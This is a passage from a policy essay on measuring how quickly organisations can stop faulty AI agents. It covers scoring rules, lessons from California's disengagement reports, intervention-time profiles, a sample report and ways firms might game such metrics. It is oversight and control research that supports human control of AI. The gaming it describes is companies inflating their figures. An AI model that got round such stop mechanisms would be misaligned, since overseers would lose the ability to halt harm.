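A score below 1.0 is red, and the project should pause. A score from 1.0 to 1.9 is yellow, and the project needs more safeguards before wider use. A score of 2.0 or more is green. Because the score is a sum, a good owner can make up for the lack of a way to stop the system. To prevent this, the school automatically rates a project red if R and S are both 0.4 or lower, and doesn't rate it green unless both are at least 0.6.

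These rules work in some cases and fail in others, as three invented projects show.

| Project | R | S | C | Score | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool that nobody can roll back, with an excellent owner | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | Yellow or red, since R is below 0.6 |
| Payment agent that staff can barely stop, with an excellent owner | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Yellow |
| Note-taking tool with weak brakes and a weak owner | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.8 | Red, automatically |

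The rule for green correctly excludes the search tool. But the payment agent avoids the automatic red because its owner is excellent, even though an excellent owner can do little about a system that won't stop. The agent is allowed to keep paying suppliers, while the harmless note-taking tool has to pause.

Marking a project red whenever R or S is low would catch the payment agent, but it would also stop the search tool, which can hardly hurt anyone. The required level of reversibility has to depend on the stakes. Ratings from 0 to 1 are a poor way to compare the two, because nobody knows whether a reversibility of 0.6 is enough for stakes of 0.7. Minutes are easier to compare. A project fails, whoever owns it, if it needs 40 minutes to recover and serious harm takes 30.

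To deal with uncertain beliefs, the school sensibly asks executives to fill in the diagnostic separately and compare their answers, and it treats a wide spread as a warning. If one director thinks the company can stop the agent in five minutes and another thinks it would take a day, the company learns without running a drill that at least one of them is wrong.

### The lesson of California's disengagement reports

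For years, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report their "disengagements" annually. A disengagement occurred when the self-driving technology failed and handed over control, or when the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists published league tables that ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

Baidu reported one disengagement about every 206 miles in 2018 and one about every 18,050 miles in 2019, which put it ahead of Waymo. It drove about 108,000 miles in 2019, compared with Waymo's 1.45 million. An almost 90-fold improvement in one year is hard to believe, though Baidu's cars may have improved a great deal.

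One reason to distrust the tables was that a company could change what it counted as a disengagement. Apple at first counted every disengagement and averaged less than a mile between them. In July 2018 it started counting only those it considered important, and its average rose to about 2,000 miles. Routes also differed, and a car on a wide suburban road at noon needs less help than one in central San Francisco at rush hour. Because a low number of disengagements brought good publicity, companies also had a reason to choose easy routes and to discourage drivers from taking over in doubtful cases, even though a cautious driver should take over in those cases.

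The reports also left out the most important driving, which was regular service. According to the California DMV, companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, the permit for such service. Waymo's robotaxis carry paying passengers under this permit. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported that the department barred the company's cars from state freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard". Anyone relying on the disengagement reports would have had no figures for the robotaxi service.

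The department proposed to replace disengagements with measures that give "a more precise picture of safety-relevant events", and it adopted new rules in April 2026. Companies must now provide data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that police can also issue a notice when a driverless car commits a moving violation. Companies have less room to redefine these events because a police officer can see a car run a red light and a bus driver can see one blocking the road. A fair ranking of companies would still have to account for where each one drives.

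An index of AI agents could easily repeat the disengagement problem if it ranked companies by how often they pause their agents. The wholesaler could improve its rank by telling clerks to leave the agent alone if fewer pauses counted as better, or by stopping the agent unnecessarily if more did. As with the override rate, the count means little unless somebody knows how many pauses were needed.

### Two firms and two harm times

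Suppose firm A can stop 60% of its AI agents in 4 minutes but can't stop the rest. Firm B can stop 98% of its agents in 20 minutes. Both times are full intervention times.

| If serious harm takes | Firm A stops in time | Firm B stops in time | Better firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0% | 0% | Neither |
| 10 minutes | 60% | 0% | A |
| 60 minutes | 60% | 98% | B |

Any single score would have to assume how common each kind of fault is. Let w be the share of faults that do serious harm after 4 to 20 minutes, and suppose that the rest take longer than 20 minutes and that a fault is equally likely in any agent. Firm A stops 60% of faults in time, and firm B stops 98% of those that take longer than 20 minutes. Firm A is therefore better when

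0.60 > 0.98 × (1 − w)

which is true when w is more than about 39%. An index that assumed 30% would rank B first, and one that assumed 50% would rank A first, though neither firm had changed. The right value also differs between users. A bank that moves money in seconds should assume a high w, and a publisher whose agents draft articles for an editor can assume a low one.

The index should instead publish the share of agents that each firm stops within each of several harm times, such as 1 minute, 10 minutes, 1 hour and 1 day. Readers can then use the figure for the harm time that matches their own risk. The index must count agents that a firm can't reach as never stopped. If firm A left them out, it could truthfully report a median of 4 minutes and would look faster than firm B at every harm time.

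The profile also has to show which agents a firm can stop. Suppose each firm runs 100 agents, of which 30 can do serious harm within 10 minutes and the other 70 need an hour.

| | Fast-harm agents stopped in time, of 30 | Slow-harm agents stopped in time, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A, if it can stop all the fast-harm agents | 30 | 30 |
| Firm A, if it can stop none of them | 0 | 60 |
| Firm B | 0 | 68 to 70 |

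Firm A's headline figure of "60% in 4 minutes" fits both of the first two rows. In one case it is protected against its most urgent faults, and in the other it does worse than firm B against slow faults and no better against fast ones. Each firm should therefore sort its agents by harm time before reporting how many it can stop.

### A minimum report

An organisation could report all of this on one page for each important system. The wholesaler's page might look like this after a year of drills.

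| Item | What to state | The wholesaler's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every running system, its processes and tools, and its estimated harm time | One payment agent with twelve processes and four tools; harm time 30 minutes |
| Coverage | The share of processes that the intervention reached, and how somebody counted them | 12 of 12, counted on the machines themselves |
| Times | Median and 95th percentile of intervention time, or every time if there are fewer than 20 | 9, 14 and 26 minutes, and one of more than 60 |
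| Drill type and date | Which of the five tests, when, with what fault and under what conditions | Four unannounced live drills, in February, May, August and November; three with duplicate payments and one with false accounts |
| Failures | Every missed deadline or aborted drill, with the cause | November: the alert went to a clerk who had left the company |
| False stops | How many, and what they cost | Three, which delayed 40 payments by up to five hours |
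| Restart | How long it took, on what conditions, and what went wrong afterwards | Two to five hours, after a manager had checked every order against the bank's records; no supplier paid twice |
| Verification | Who checked the results, what they saw and who paid them | An outside auditor, paid by the wholesaler, who chose the dates and read the bank's list of orders |

A supplier could see from this page that the wholesaler stopped the agent within its harm time in three of four drills and met its own 15-minute target in only two. Four drills are far too few to support a claim of 95% reliability, but the supplier can see how few there were and could ask whether the wholesaler has corrected its list of contacts.

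The harm time is the weakest entry because the wholesaler estimated it. The wholesaler should show the figures behind the estimate, so that an auditor could object if it counted only its own losses and ignored those of a small supplier that goes unpaid.

### Gaming, disclosure, false assurance and cost

Companies will try to improve their figures without improving their ability to stop their agents. For example, a firm that can stop only 6 of its 10 agents that send money could add 90 note-taking bots that anyone can switch off, raising its coverage from 60% to 96%. Sorting agents by harm time prevents this, since the firm would still report 6 out of 10 in the urgent group. Letting the auditor pick the dates prevents a firm from running drills only in quiet periods. Reporting false stops exposes a firm that halts everything at the slightest doubt.

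A firm could still game the measure by arguing that the clock should start later, or that an embarrassing failure was not a fault. The best protection is to use times logged by someone else, such as the bank's record of when each order arrived. California's new penalty for robotaxis that block emergency services for more than 30 minutes, reported by Engadget, allows this because the fire crew can time the delay itself.

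Publishing the results could also help attackers. If the wholesaler's page showed that nobody answered on Saturday nights, a criminal would know when to send false invoices. The wholesaler could tell its auditor and its bank immediately, and publish that detail only after fixing the problem. Coverage and stopping times are less sensitive, although a very poor figure would still mark a company as an easy target. For a hospital or a power company, it may be better to give the full report to a regulator and publish only figures for the whole industry. The drawback is that customers would find it harder to choose between suppliers.

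False assurance is probably the most serious objection. Pun's comparison with racing brakes is meant to encourage companies, because good brakes let a driver go faster, but a good report may lead a company to run its agent faster too. If the wholesaler responds to a good year by letting the agent send twice as many payments per hour, losses build up twice as fast and the harm time falls from 30 minutes to 15, so the drill that took 26 minutes would have been too slow. The report should therefore expire whenever the agent's speed, permissions or payment limit changes, and it should list the conditions that nobody has tested. It should also give results without a badge or a pass mark, since people remember a badge longer than its conditions. A determined manager could still quote only the best number.

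Small firms may not have the resources for this work. An unannounced drill takes weeks to plan, and a bakery that uses AI to write its newsletter has no reason to run one. The duty should depend on harm time and possible loss, so most small users would have nothing to report. A small firm with a riskier system could rely on its software supplier for part of the evidence. Microsoft, for instance, describes controls that let administrators activate, block or revoke agents. A supplier of such controls could test them once for all its customers and give each an inventory and a record of stopping times.

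The firm would still have to test its own people. A weekly test alert that takes the person on duty ten minutes would take less than nine hours a year. The bank would also have to cooperate, and it may see little reason to do so for a small customer. Unless banks offer a standard way to send test payments, full drills may be practical only for larger companies.

### Comparing countries

A comparison between countries needs the same type of drill, with the same fault in the same kind of system, at the same local hour and with the same amount of warning. Timing has to start at the same event. Each country's sample has to be drawn at random from all the companies that use such systems, because companies that volunteer are likely to be the best prepared. The auditors who check the results should be equally independent in each country. A company that never responds has to count as a failure.

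A country's overall rate depends on its mix of systems as well as on how its companies perform in drills. Suppose that companies in two countries perform identically, stopping 90% of slow-harm agents in time and 50% of fast-harm agents. Fast-harm agents make up 20% of the total in the first country and 60% in the second, which has a large financial industry. The first country's overall rate is then 82% and the second's is 66%, solely because of the mix. Statisticians correct for this by applying the same mix to both countries. With half the agents in each group, both would score 70%.

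Incident counts are harder to correct because they depend on reporting rules. A country that requires companies to report every serious AI failure will record more failures than one that doesn't, so it may look worse even though its rules are better. Drills avoid this problem if they follow the same procedure everywhere.

Whether other differences should stay in the comparison depends on its purpose. For example, if a country's companies mostly rent models from abroad, they may have to wait for a developer whose staff are off duty. A study of how well companies train their staff should remove this delay by giving every company a developer who answers immediately, but a study of how well a country could cope with a faulty model should keep the delay, because it would occur in a real emergency. The same applies to legal differences, such as whether an authority may order a system to be stopped.

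Even a well-designed study would have trouble ranking countries precisely. If auditors ran drills at 100 randomly chosen companies in each of two countries and about half succeeded, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. An index based on samples of that size should place countries in a few broad groups instead of ranking them individually.
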